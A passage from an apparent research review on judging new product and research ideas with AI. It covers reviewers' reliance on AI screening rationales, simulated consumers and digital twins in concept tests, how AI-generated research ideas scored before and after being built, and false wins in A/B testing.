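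| Recommendation | 68 | 8 | 76 | 80% |
| Recommendation with rationale | 71 | 5 | 76 | 86% |

With the AI's recommendation, reviewers make 11 more correct decisions overall, although they avoid only 8 of the AI's mistakes, compared with 13 on their own. Adding the rationale makes them follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. The number of correct decisions stays at 76, so a manager who looked only at that total would miss the additional AI mistakes that reviewers accept.

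The 2026 version uses the term "productive overrides" for cases where a person correctly goes against the AI (the second column in this example). According to Wright, the researchers found that rationales reduced these overrides because people accepted persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

One objection is that human overrides are not worth protecting if the AI is better. Felipe Csaszar made this argument in Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026). In his Kickstarter experiment, the best language model did much better than human evaluators. He calls the loss of accuracy from adding people to a strong model the "Augmentation Trap". By this argument, the screeners at MIT Solve should have agreed with the AI more.

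The published comparison doesn't show whether the screeners' overrides helped, because it doesn't include results for the AI alone. If the AI's 20 passes were better than any group's choices, the overrides did harm on balance, but if they were worse, the screeners improved on the AI even while relying on it. The answer could also differ between criteria, because a model that reliably detects a missing prototype may be bad at judging what deserves a second look.

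In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), an earlier field experiment with recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua examined whether people pay less attention as the AI they work with gets better. Lane and colleagues cite it as one reason to worry that reviewers will give up their own agency and accountability.

If a careful check takes two and a half minutes and the AI is wrong on 20% of submissions, a reviewer who checks everything comes across a mistake about every 12 or 13 minutes. If the AI is wrong on 2%, more than two hours pass between mistakes. Few people can stay alert for that long with nothing to find, and a sensible reviewer may decide the effort isn't worth it. Each remaining mistake is then more likely to get through. The MIT Solve experiment can't show whether this happens, because every screener with AI got recommendations of the same quality.

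### The clock, the model and the missing outcomes

Two and a half minutes is a tight but not unrealistic limit. MIT Solve estimates that manually reviewing its 2,900 or so applications in 2025 would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. With more time, screeners could have checked the rationale against the application, and the rationale might then have helped them. Reviewers with thousands of short product ideas to review will probably have less time for each, so the experiment may understate the problem for them.

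The screeners also decided about 25 seconds faster in their second condition than in their first, and they passed about 5 percentage points fewer submissions. Some had spent the first half of the session seeing a strict AI's recommendations and may have applied its standard to their later, unaided decisions. If so, the true effect of the AI is larger than the comparison shows, even though the researchers adjusted for order.

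The model was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from spring 2024, which is very old by now. Newer models could change the result in either direction. If their recommendations are more accurate, following them does less harm. But they also write better, and a better-written case for a wrong rejection is harder to resist. The effect also depends on the 75% threshold. With a lower threshold, the AI would have rejected fewer submissions, so there would have been fewer opportunities for false rejections.

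Nobody knows which of the 48 ventures went on to succeed, so a false rejection in this experiment is a disagreement with a panel of experts. Experts can also undervalue unusual work, as the engineering consultancy's panels may have done when they were busy. If the judges and the AI both favour clear, conventional applications, their agreement overstates how much the AI helped. The warning about unconventional submissions is the hardest to verify with these data because it depends on the panel recognising potential that ordinary criteria miss.

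MIT Solve went on to use such a tool. *Did AI Get It Right?*, published by MIT Solve, describes how the tool gives each application a probability of passing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". By MIT Solve's own account, this halved screening time in 2025 while maintaining quality, and AI assistance helped novice reviewers most. The experiment found similar effects on experts and non-experts, which is consistent with novices benefiting most, since an equal shift towards the AI's view helps more when a reviewer's unaided decisions are worse.

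### Other experiments on rationales

A second large behavioural experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), gave people AI predictions with explanations that varied in persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely on the predictions somewhat more, but accuracy was about the same as with predictions alone, regardless of how persuasive the explanations were. Some early evidence suggested that the most persuasive versions made decisions worse. So the main MIT Solve result, more compliance without better decisions, doesn't seem to be limited to health ventures or to that competition's judges.

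In medicine, rationales may have a benefit that the measures of decision quality at MIT Solve would miss. DHInsights reports on a study in which a language model's explanations did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. That could help in screening if uncertain cases go to a second reader. But the physicians probably had enough background to judge the explanations, and a screener working outside their own field may not.

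Explanations can also make people less likely to follow an AI's recommendations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers who used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When the explanation showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

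The difference from MIT Solve probably comes from what the text contained. Chan's explanations disclosed something about how the AI had reached its prediction, and some participants objected to it. GPT-4's rationales at MIT Solve were arguments for the verdict, mostly about the applicant, so a screener could disagree with them but would learn little from them about the model's weaknesses.

Overriding AI recommendations more often does not necessarily improve decisions. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than the others. Rationales made people follow the AI more often in one experiment and less often in the other, regardless of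 whether the AI was right.

Some results suggest that rationales can help if reviewers have a reason to use them. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research in which changing the mental effort and benefit of using an explanation could reduce errors from overreliance. The effort was high at MIT Solve, where screeners had up to a thousand words to read with a timer running, and they got the same pay or course credit whether or not they caught a mistake.

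A rationale can also cover both sides of a decision. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites work on fact-checking in which people relied less on a language model's wrong predictions when it presented evidence both for and against a claim. The rationales at MIT Solve supported only one verdict, so a screener who wanted the case for a submission the AI recommended rejecting had to find it in the application within the time limit.

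## Testing concepts on simulated consumers

Ideas that pass the screen usually go to a concept test, which is a survey of potential customers, but companies can rarely afford to test them all. Some companies now have a language model take the survey first. They prompt it to answer as a customer would, repeat this for hundreds of customer profiles, and then survey people about the concepts that do well.

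Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) compared such simulated consumers with real ones in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans, 150 to 400 per survey, had rated hypothetical personal care products. Each survey covered one concept, described on a slide that often included a picture.

### From a persona to a five-point rating

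Maier and colleagues created a simulated respondent for every real one. They prompted GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to take part in a product survey as a person with the real respondent's age, gender, income and other known characteristics. They then showed the model the slide and asked, "How likely are you to purchase the product?"

When the researchers asked the models for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. So the researchers asked for a short reply in the model's own words instead. One simulated consumer wrote, "Sounds expensive, and I'm not sure I buy all that 'microbiome' talk."

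To turn such a reply into a rating, the researchers wrote five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale. They converted the reply and the anchors into text embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity between the reply and each anchor. If s(k) is the similarity to anchor k, the probability of rating k is

p(k) = (s(k) − s_min) / Σ (s(j) − s_min)

where s_min is the lowest of the five similarities and the sum runs over all five anchors.

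Suppose a simulated consumer reads about the shoe with the folding heel and replies, "I'd like these for weddings, but I'd want to see the hinge first." The anchors and similarities in this example are invented.

| Anchor statement | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It's very unlikely that I'd buy it | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2. I probably wouldn't buy it | 0.52 | 0.02 | 10% |
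| 3. I might or might not buy it | 0.56 | 0.06 | 30% |
| 4. I'd probably buy it | 0.58 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 5. It's very likely that I'd buy it | 0.54 | 0.04 | 20% |

The reply is scored as 10% a 2, 30% a 3 and so on, for an average of 3.7. Subtracting the lowest similarity makes a large difference because all five anchors are about buying something, so any reply about buying resembles all of them. Without the subtraction, each rating would get close to 20%.

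Maier and colleagues did this with six sets of anchors and averaged the results. They collected two replies from each simulated consumer. The concept's simulated purchase intent is the average over all the consumers in a survey.

### How closely the simulated panels matched people

The paper's main claim is that the method reaches 90% of human test-retest reliability, although the researchers didn't survey the same people twice. Instead, they split each human panel in half at random, 2,000 times, and calculated how well the two halves' average ratings correlated across the 57 concepts. They then calculated how well the simulated averages correlated with those of one half, and divided that correlation by the one between the two human halves.

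The 90% is therefore not a share of correct predictions. The plain correlation between simulated and human averages was 0.72, so the simulation accounts for about half of the variation between concepts. Under the normal model used earlier, it would pick the concept that people preferred in about 76% of pairs. A simulation could also score above 100%. Both halves of a human panel contain sampling noise, so a perfect prediction of what customers think on average would score about 115%, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

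The next table shows the results for GPT-4o. The last column shows how closely the distribution of its answers on the 1 to 5 scale matched that of human answers, where a score of 1 means identical.

| How the simulated consumers answered | Share of human reliability, full slide | Share of human reliability, text only | Match with the human spread of answers, full slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a number | 81.7% | 89.6% | 0.26 |
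| In words, which the same model then rated | 84.7% | 69.2% | 0.72 |
| In words, compared with anchors | 90.2% | 82.5% | 0.88 |

The text-only column is the closest to ideas that have just passed screening, which have no artwork yet. In that column, asking GPT-4o for a number ranked the concepts better than the anchor method did. With Gemini, the anchor method was slightly ahead, but its score fell from 90.6% with the slide to 73.0% with text alone. The anchor method's clearest advantage is that its answers are spread over the scale as people's are, which a company that only wants to rank its concepts may not need.

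A realistic spread of ratings can even be misleading. Without demographic details in the prompt, Gemini's answers matched the human spread better than before (0.91), with many 4s and 5s. But its share of human reliability fell to 50% with the best set of anchors and to 15.5% with all six averaged, because it rated nearly every product about equally favorably.

It is less clear why the details help so much. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites work by Venkit and others in which demographic attributes explained only about 1.5% of the variance in how similarly two people respond. A profile built from age and income is therefore a poor guide to any real individual. It may help mainly by giving the model reasons to object, such as a tight budget. Maier and colleagues found that the simulated consumers reproduced the effects of age and income fairly well, but the effects of gender and region less well.

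The simulation did use what was on the slides. A conventional machine-learning model was trained on half of the surveys, using the respondents' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. It reached only 65% on the other half.

There are two reasons to expect lower figures elsewhere. The researchers adjusted the anchor statements by hand on these same 57 surveys, and they say it is unclear how well the anchors would work on others. They also attribute the result partly to the many online discussions of personal care products in the training data. A shoe with a folding heel has far fewer reviews of similar products than a new kind of toothpaste, which has thousands.

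These concepts were hard to rank, though, because their average ratings were all close to 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 (the paper gives both figures). Raw ideas probably vary more in appeal, so the good ones would be easier to tell from the bad.

The paper names no funder. Seven of its nine authors work at PyMC Labs, a data consultancy, and two at Colgate-Palmolive. It attributes the surveys only to a leading personal care corporation, but hugobowne's *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts* describes a talk in which one author presented them as work with Colgate. PyMC Labs also promotes a Synthetic Consumers Platform based on the study. Both employers gain from a favourable result, so an independent test on new surveys would matter more than usual.

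### What happens when only the price changes

The 57 concepts differed in many ways at once. Product managers often have a narrower question, such as whether the folding heel would sell better at $40 or $60. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) found that simulated consumers can fail badly at answering such questions.

Researchers set 11 prices for each of 40 grocery products, from free to twice the regular price. About 1,000 people said whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price, and GPT-4o mini answered the same question 50 times for every combination of product and price. People were less likely to say they would buy as prices rose. The model became more likely to say so at first and then less likely, forming an inverted U, even when the researchers left out the free products. The November 2025 version of the paper reports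 this inverted U, and *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) describes the result the same way, but De Freitas and colleagues describe the simulated curves as "flat or upward-sloping".

Gui and Toubia attribute this to details missing from the prompt. A survey respondent remembers what cola costs, and the price the researcher shows them doesn't change that memory. A simulated customer has no past until the model fills one in, and the model can base it on the price in the prompt. The researchers asked the model to fill in the missing details, and it gave a higher last price paid, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date when the cola's price was higher. An expensive cola then seems normally priced, and a cheap one seems close to expiry.

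In the notation of causal inference, the researchers want P(buy | do(price = p)), the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price to p and nothing else changes. But the prompt could equally mean P(buy | price = p), the chance of a purchase in the kind of situation where that price occurs. Real-world text mostly reflects the second probability, because shops don't set prices at random.

Filling in the details by hand only partly solves the problem. Adding demographics improved the curve but did not fix it. When the researchers also stated the price of a product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it was no more expensive and never otherwise. Few shoppers compare prices that strictly, but the prompt had drawn attention to the comparison.

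Disclosing the experiment worked better. The new prompt stated that the survey had drawn the price at random from a given range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know how it was chosen. The price then carries no information about the shop or the product. Disclosure reduced the average error in purchase probability for every OpenAI model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. Part of the gain may have come from a second change, because the new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's behaviour as an expert, while the old one had told it to act as the customer.

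| GPT-4o mini | Average error, experiment hidden | Average error, experiment disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Trained on people's answers about other product groups | 0.134 | 0.113 |

The lower row covers models trained and tested with the experiment either hidden or disclosed. An error of 0.397 means the model's purchase probabilities were still off by about 40 percentage points on average. Training on human answers removed most of that error, and disclosure then reduced it slightly further.

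### Digital twins and the biases they lack

A simulated customer's past can also be taken from a real person. In this research, a digital twin is a language model that is given one person's answers to a long list of questions and must answer new ones as that person would. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, who each spent almost two and a half hours on the survey. The survey included Gui and Toubia's pricing study. The twins bought less as prices rose, except that they reacted oddly to free products.

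On questions the researchers had held back, the twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for the same people answering again about two weeks later. The twins' accuracy was 88% of the people's, but random guessing is 59.2% accurate on these questions. The twins' improvement over guessing was about 56% as large as the people's.

Some of the twins' mistakes matter for new products. People tend to keep using something because they have already paid for it (the sunk cost fallacy), but the twins showed the reverse effect in the experiment that tested this. When Toubia and colleagues offered a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, about 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of the twins. The twins also failed to reproduce the Allais pattern, in which people's choices between gambles contradict one another. They did reproduce several other biases,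 including responding differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss.

De Freitas and colleagues argue that irrational habits such as the sunk cost fallacy often decide whether people adopt something really new. For example, a shopper who owns four pairs of uncomfortable heels may refuse to buy folding heels because of what the old pairs cost. A simulation that leaves out this habit would overstate demand for the folding heels.

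In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The digital twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at only 0.20 on average. Accuracy was 0.748 for the full twins, 0.746 for simulated people given only demographics, and 0.734 for a model given no personal information. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

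This is consistent with the 0.72 correlation in the Colgate-Palmolive study, because Maier and colleagues correlated average ratings across products, while Peng and colleagues correlated answers to the same question across people. A simulation can correctly predict that most people prefer one toothpaste to another without predicting who the exceptions are.

The twins' averages were not very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people. Surveying more people reduces that error, but adding more twins doesn't help in the same way because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

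Peng and colleagues also compared well-known experiments with new ones. The twins showed a strong default effect (a preference for whichever option is already selected) in a classic experiment but none in a new version the researchers designed. The model had probably learned the published result from its training data. A company that checks a simulation against famous experiments or established products could therefore overestimate how well it will predict responses to a new product.

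### New features and customer groups

*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) examined how far a simulation can go beyond what customers already know. It used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in features and price. If customers will pay up to $50 more for a laptop with a certain feature, the feature is worth $50 to them.

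Brand and colleagues got realistic values for existing features, mainly using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. For features missing from their earlier surveys, further training on people's past choices in the same product category brought the model closer to new human answers. De Freitas and colleagues, who cite a 2026 version of the study, give a projector built into a laptop as an example of such a feature. The training did not help in a different category, so it would be most useful for a company extending an existing line.

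The model could not recover differences between customer groups, such as those with high and low incomes. De Freitas and colleagues report that training it on data from separate groups even made the simulated groups more alike. This could hide all the demand for the folding heel. If commuters are a tenth of customers and would pay $30 for the hinge, while everyone else would pay nothing, the average value is $3. A manager who sees only that average will drop the idea.

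### Filtering with a model and correcting it with people

Many of the researchers who report these failures still think simulation is useful as a filter. De Freitas and colleagues recommend it for narrowing a large set of candidates before human evaluation. Brand and colleagues suggest much the same for new features. *TwinStore* (2026), which describes simulated shoppers in a virtual shop, says its platform should narrow the options before a test with real customers.

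A filter can be useful even with a lot of error. Suppose a company has 100 concepts and uses simulated ratings to choose 20 to test with people. If simulated and human averages correlate at 0.72, as in the Colgate-Palmolive study, the concept that people would rate highest is among those 20 about 90% of the time under the normal model. If the correlation is only 0.4, perhaps because the category is unfamiliar, that falls to about 57%. This is much better than the 20% from choosing at random, but the company would discard its best concept more than 40% of the time and wouldn't know, because it doesn't test the rejected concepts with people.

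Having people rate a sample of the concepts can reveal such problems and partly correct them. In an invented example, the shoe company simulates ratings for 300 concepts and has customers rate 40 of them, chosen at random. The simulated ratings are on average 0.4 too low for products with moving parts and 0.1 too high for the rest. Correcting for this raises the folding heel from 3.6 to 4.0, which puts it ahead of a padded flat shoe that drops from 3.9 to 3.8. As with triage, the sample has to include concepts that the model ranked low.

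Statisticians have developed more careful methods that combine simulated answers with human ones. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) does this for conjoint questions. De Freitas and colleagues report that in the paper's 2026 version, combining the answers can reduce both the error and the cost of the survey, while replacing people with a model can make the bias worse. They describe three other papers from 2026 that support the approach. Ludwig and others explain why an estimate that uses model answers needs human data to measure the model's errors. Leng and others reweight simulated customer profiles until their combined answers match human totals. Brynjolfsson and others found that simulated answers came closer to real ones when the model also received people's answers to related questions, although results varied between products and demographic groups.

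How much a company saves by combining human and simulated ratings depends on what it wants to know. Suppose 100 people rate one concept, and the company uses their digital twins to make the average more precise. If the correlation between person and twin is 0.20, the best linear adjustment reduces the variance of that average by 0.20², or 4%, which is worth about four more respondents. Between concepts, the correlation may be as high as 0.72, which squared is 52%. On these figures, simulations are much more useful for choosing which concepts people should rate than for replacing some of the raters.

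### Shared blind spots

Filtering concepts with simulated consumers becomes riskier when a related model also wrote the concepts. At Colgate-Palmolive, a generative system produces text and images for new concepts, human marketers review them, and "digital consumer twins" then react to them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI Focus Shifts to Innovation at Colgate-Palmolive*. If a company also uses a model for triage, similar models could generate an idea, recommend it and simulate the demand for it.

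De Freitas and colleagues say studies of dozens of language models have found that different models tend to produce similar ideas. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a model simulating a specific person gave answers closer to those it gave without any personal information (an average gap of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to that person's own answers (0.252). The answers of a thousand simulated consumers may therefore be small variations on one opinion.

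Peng and colleagues also found that the twins gave ideas lower creativity ratings because the ideas came from humans. This bias depends on the model being told the source, which a company can leave out.

None of these studies followed ideas through the whole chain, so the combined effect is an inference based on the assumption that the models' errors are correlated. Suppose a triage model's scores and a simulated panel's ratings each correlate with true quality at 0.5. If their errors are independent, the average of the two correlates with quality at 0.63. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the average reaches only 0.52, so the simulated panel adds almost nothing.

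If a simulated panel has the same weaknesses as the triage model, the company could easily miss it. The ideas that pass triage include many that the triage model overrated. An independent panel would rate those ideas lower, and the company would notice the difference. The simulated panel would overrate them again, and the company could mistake the agreement for confirmation. If both models rate an inflatable study booth highly because it has an ergonomic seat, the company still doesn't know whether students want one.

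Related models may instead agree because they have learned the same true things about customers, and the best model in the Kickstarter experiment predicted real funding better than investors did. Writing an idea and predicting who will buy it are also different tasks, so a model that writes dull ideas could still be good at recognising popular ones.

Maier and colleagues' result can't settle this, because they don't say whether AI wrote any of the 57 concepts. A company with its own human panel could test this by having people and simulated consumers rate the same unlabeled mix of human and AI concepts. If the simulated consumers overrate the AI concepts more than the human ones, relative to the panel, the models share a bias that matters for the company's decisions.

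## When building the idea overturns the review: research projects and software features

Screening panels, triage models and simulated consumers all evaluate an idea from its description. Building the idea gives a company evidence that no description contains, and that evidence can reverse the verdict. The most direct comparisons come from computer science research and software features, which are much cheaper to build than a shoe.

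### How AI research ideas scored on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers $300 each to write one research idea, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. The ideas had to propose new ways of prompting a language model, for example to reduce factual errors or improve its code. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average.

The competing ideas came from an AI agent built on the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent looked up relevant papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. The researchers removed duplicates, which they defined as ideas whose text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea. Only about 200 ideas per topic were left, although the researchers had listed all the earlier titles in the prompt and instructed the model not to repeat them.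 Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas until the number of distinct ideas levelled off.

The model then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs. Si also picked a second set of 49 by hand, and only 17 of those were among the model's picks.

Before the review, a language model rewrote every idea in the same style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. Then 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews, spending about half an hour on each, and scored the ideas from 1 to 10.

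| | Human ideas | AI ideas, picked by the model | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The researchers analysed the scores in three ways, and novelty was the only measure on which both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher in all three.

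The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI ideas, by contrast, were the top picks from a large pool.

The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them in half and used each half's scores to separate the best quarter of ideas from the worst. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on the same measure was 72% for papers submitted to a major AI conference, which reviewers could judge on actual results. Newer models haven't obviously made judging easier. In *Ideation Arena*, which included ideas from GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus, experts agreed on overall quality 57% of the time, although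 that study calculated agreement differently.

### How the same ideas scored once built

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and got a random idea from those topics without learning who wrote it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind, writing 181 reviews.

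| Score after building | Human ideas (85 reviews) | AI ideas (96 reviews) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.93 | 4.73 | 0.21 |
| Excitement | 4.52 | 3.90 | 0.01 |
| Effectiveness | 4.84 | 4.12 | 0.01 |
| Soundness | 5.38 | 4.73 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 4.00 | 3.41 | 0.01 |

In this analysis, the human ideas were significantly better on everything except novelty. But when the researchers first averaged each idea's reviews, none of the differences was significant.

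The second analysis is safer because reviews of the same project aren't independent. If a project fails badly, all four or five of its reviewers will probably give it low scores, and counting each review separately treats one failure as several. The first analysis also tested only whether AI ideas scored lower, which makes it easier to get a significant result. The human ideas may well have been better once built, but 43 projects are too few to establish that.

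The change in each idea's score gives a clearer result, because it compares every idea with itself.

| | Human, on paper | Human, built | Change | AI, on paper | AI, built | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

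Before they were built, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Once the ideas were built, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four, which erased the lead.

Part of the fall is probably due to which ideas the builders happened to get. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness on paper, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the human ideas. Scores that are high partly by luck tend to fall when new reviewers judge the same work, even if nobody builds it. If both groups had started at the full averages and ended where they did, the gap between their changes in effectiveness would be about 1.1 points instead of 1.8.

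This kind of luck explains little of the fall in novelty, because the ideas that were built had scored close to the full set's averages for novelty before building. The fall is strange because the builders kept the proposed methods. Perhaps reviewers can more easily recognise a familiar technique behind an impressive name when they read a finished paper. A reviewer of the finished project for one AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", found that it did not do much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

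Differences in the builders' work don't seem to explain the fall either. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally on code quality and how closely they followed the original idea. But builders spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113.

The scores on paper were also poor at predicting which ideas would do well within each group. The correlation between ideas' overall scores before and after building was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few projects, each correlation could be off by about 0.4, so these experts may have been as good as the weak panel in the screening arithmetic, which had a correlation of 0.3, but they probably weren't much better.

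### What reviewers missed on paper

Si and colleagues compared the written comments from the two rounds. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. One wrote that the value of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Almost all the reviewers of finished projects discussed the results, and many based their scores on them.

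Finished projects also revealed problems that reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements. An expert could have spotted some of these in the proposals, but others only appeared when someone tried to carry out the work. One AI proposal called for tests on moral dilemmas from a named dataset, and the builder dropped the tests because the dataset didn't exist.

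Some AI proposals also included human evaluation that the builders didn't carry out. "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The builder replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. Builders made this substitution in six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones.

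Removing those six ideas did not change the main result, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the fall. But the six ideas show how a plausible detail can make an idea look better in writing, as the ergonomic seat may have done for the inflatable study booth in the Wharton experiment.

### Do newer models close the gap?

No study seems to have used 2026 models to repeat the full comparison, in which people build both human and AI ideas. The closest work tests AI ideas automatically or judges them on paper.

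*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human builders with software. Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 proposed ways to train small language models, and a model then wrote the code and ran the experiment. On one task, the existing method solved 48.0% of maths problems, while the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 60.4%. After using test results to guide further rounds of ideas, the system reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student on the same task in a Stanford course.

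On the other task, the system cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1. These results show that newer models can find working ideas when they get to test hundreds of them. But the experiment had no comparable set of human ideas, so we can't tell from it whether a typical AI idea is now as good as a human one.

The experiment also shows how much a result can depend on the builder. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas for the maths task ran successfully 84% of the time when Claude built them, but only 42% of the time when GPT-5 did. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that building an idea is costly and that the result reflects both the quality of the idea and the skill of the builder. A company that drops a product after one bad prototype may therefore be judging the prototype maker's work rather than the idea.

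Newer models score higher for research ideas in *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), where total scores rise from below 5 for GPT-4o to about 7 for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But these scores are for unbuilt ideas, and scores of this kind proved unreliable when researchers built the earlier ideas.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with research papers from 2026 in blind review. The proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. The papers had an advantage because projects that fail are less likely to become papers. Reviewers flagged 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated, so a dislike of AI writing may have lowered some scores.

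Other evidence suggests that how original an idea sounds is a poor guide to what researchers later do. *HindSight* (2026) checked whether AI-generated ideas resembled later research. One system looked up existing papers before generating ideas. Among its ideas, those that a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later work (a correlation of −0.29), while those it rated as more feasible were more likely to (0.25). But a match doesn't mean the idea succeeded, and a truly original idea might match nothing for years.

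The weak point may also differ between fields. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations on idea quality and by 0.90 on execution, so the AI ideas looked worse even apart from their execution.

### How often software features work

Software companies can test ideas on real customers in large numbers. In an A/B test, a company shows a new feature to a random group of users and the old version to another, then compares the groups on a target such as purchases per visitor.

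Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected published estimates of how often tested changes truly improve the target.

| Company | Share of tested changes that help |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb's search team | 8% |

These figures cover ideas that someone already thought worth building, so most ideas that pass informal review at these companies don't help. Many of the estimates predate modern language models, so they mainly reflect how well people choose among human ideas. Kohavi and colleagues call them ballpark figures because companies count success differently and nobody knows the true rates.

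Reviewers can be useful even if few of the features they approve succeed. If 10% of the approved features help but only 1% of the rejected ones would have, the reviewers have done a lot of good. The companies would have to build and test some rejected features to measure that difference. Mature products are also hard to improve because earlier teams have already made the obvious changes.

Reviewers can also undervalue excellent ideas. People at Microsoft underestimated one change to Bing until a test showed that it raised revenue by 12%, an increase worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. It became the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

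The success rate of tests also differs from the success rate of ideas. Kohavi and Chen note that people often wrongly use "idea" and "experiment" interchangeably. A team may test one idea five times with different designs. If each design has an independent 10% chance of working, there is a 41% chance that at least one will work.

### When the test itself is wrong

Like a screening panel, an A/B test can miss a good idea or pass a useless one. Companies usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of a given size, which is called the test's power. Under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a useless change has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck and a 2.5% chance of looking harmful.

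Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes and 10% of them help. The tests detect 80 of the 100 helpful changes. They also show improvements for 2.5% of the other 900, which adds 22.5 false wins on average. The company counts about 102 wins, and 22% of them are false.

In general, if a share h of the changes help, the false share of the wins is

0.025 × (1 − h) / (0.025 × (1 − h) + power × h)

This share rises quickly when the tests have too few users or when fewer of the ideas are good.

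| 1,000 tests | 10% help, 80% power | 10% help, 20% power | 2% help, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| True wins | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| False wins | 22.5 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| False share of wins | 22% | 53% | 60% |

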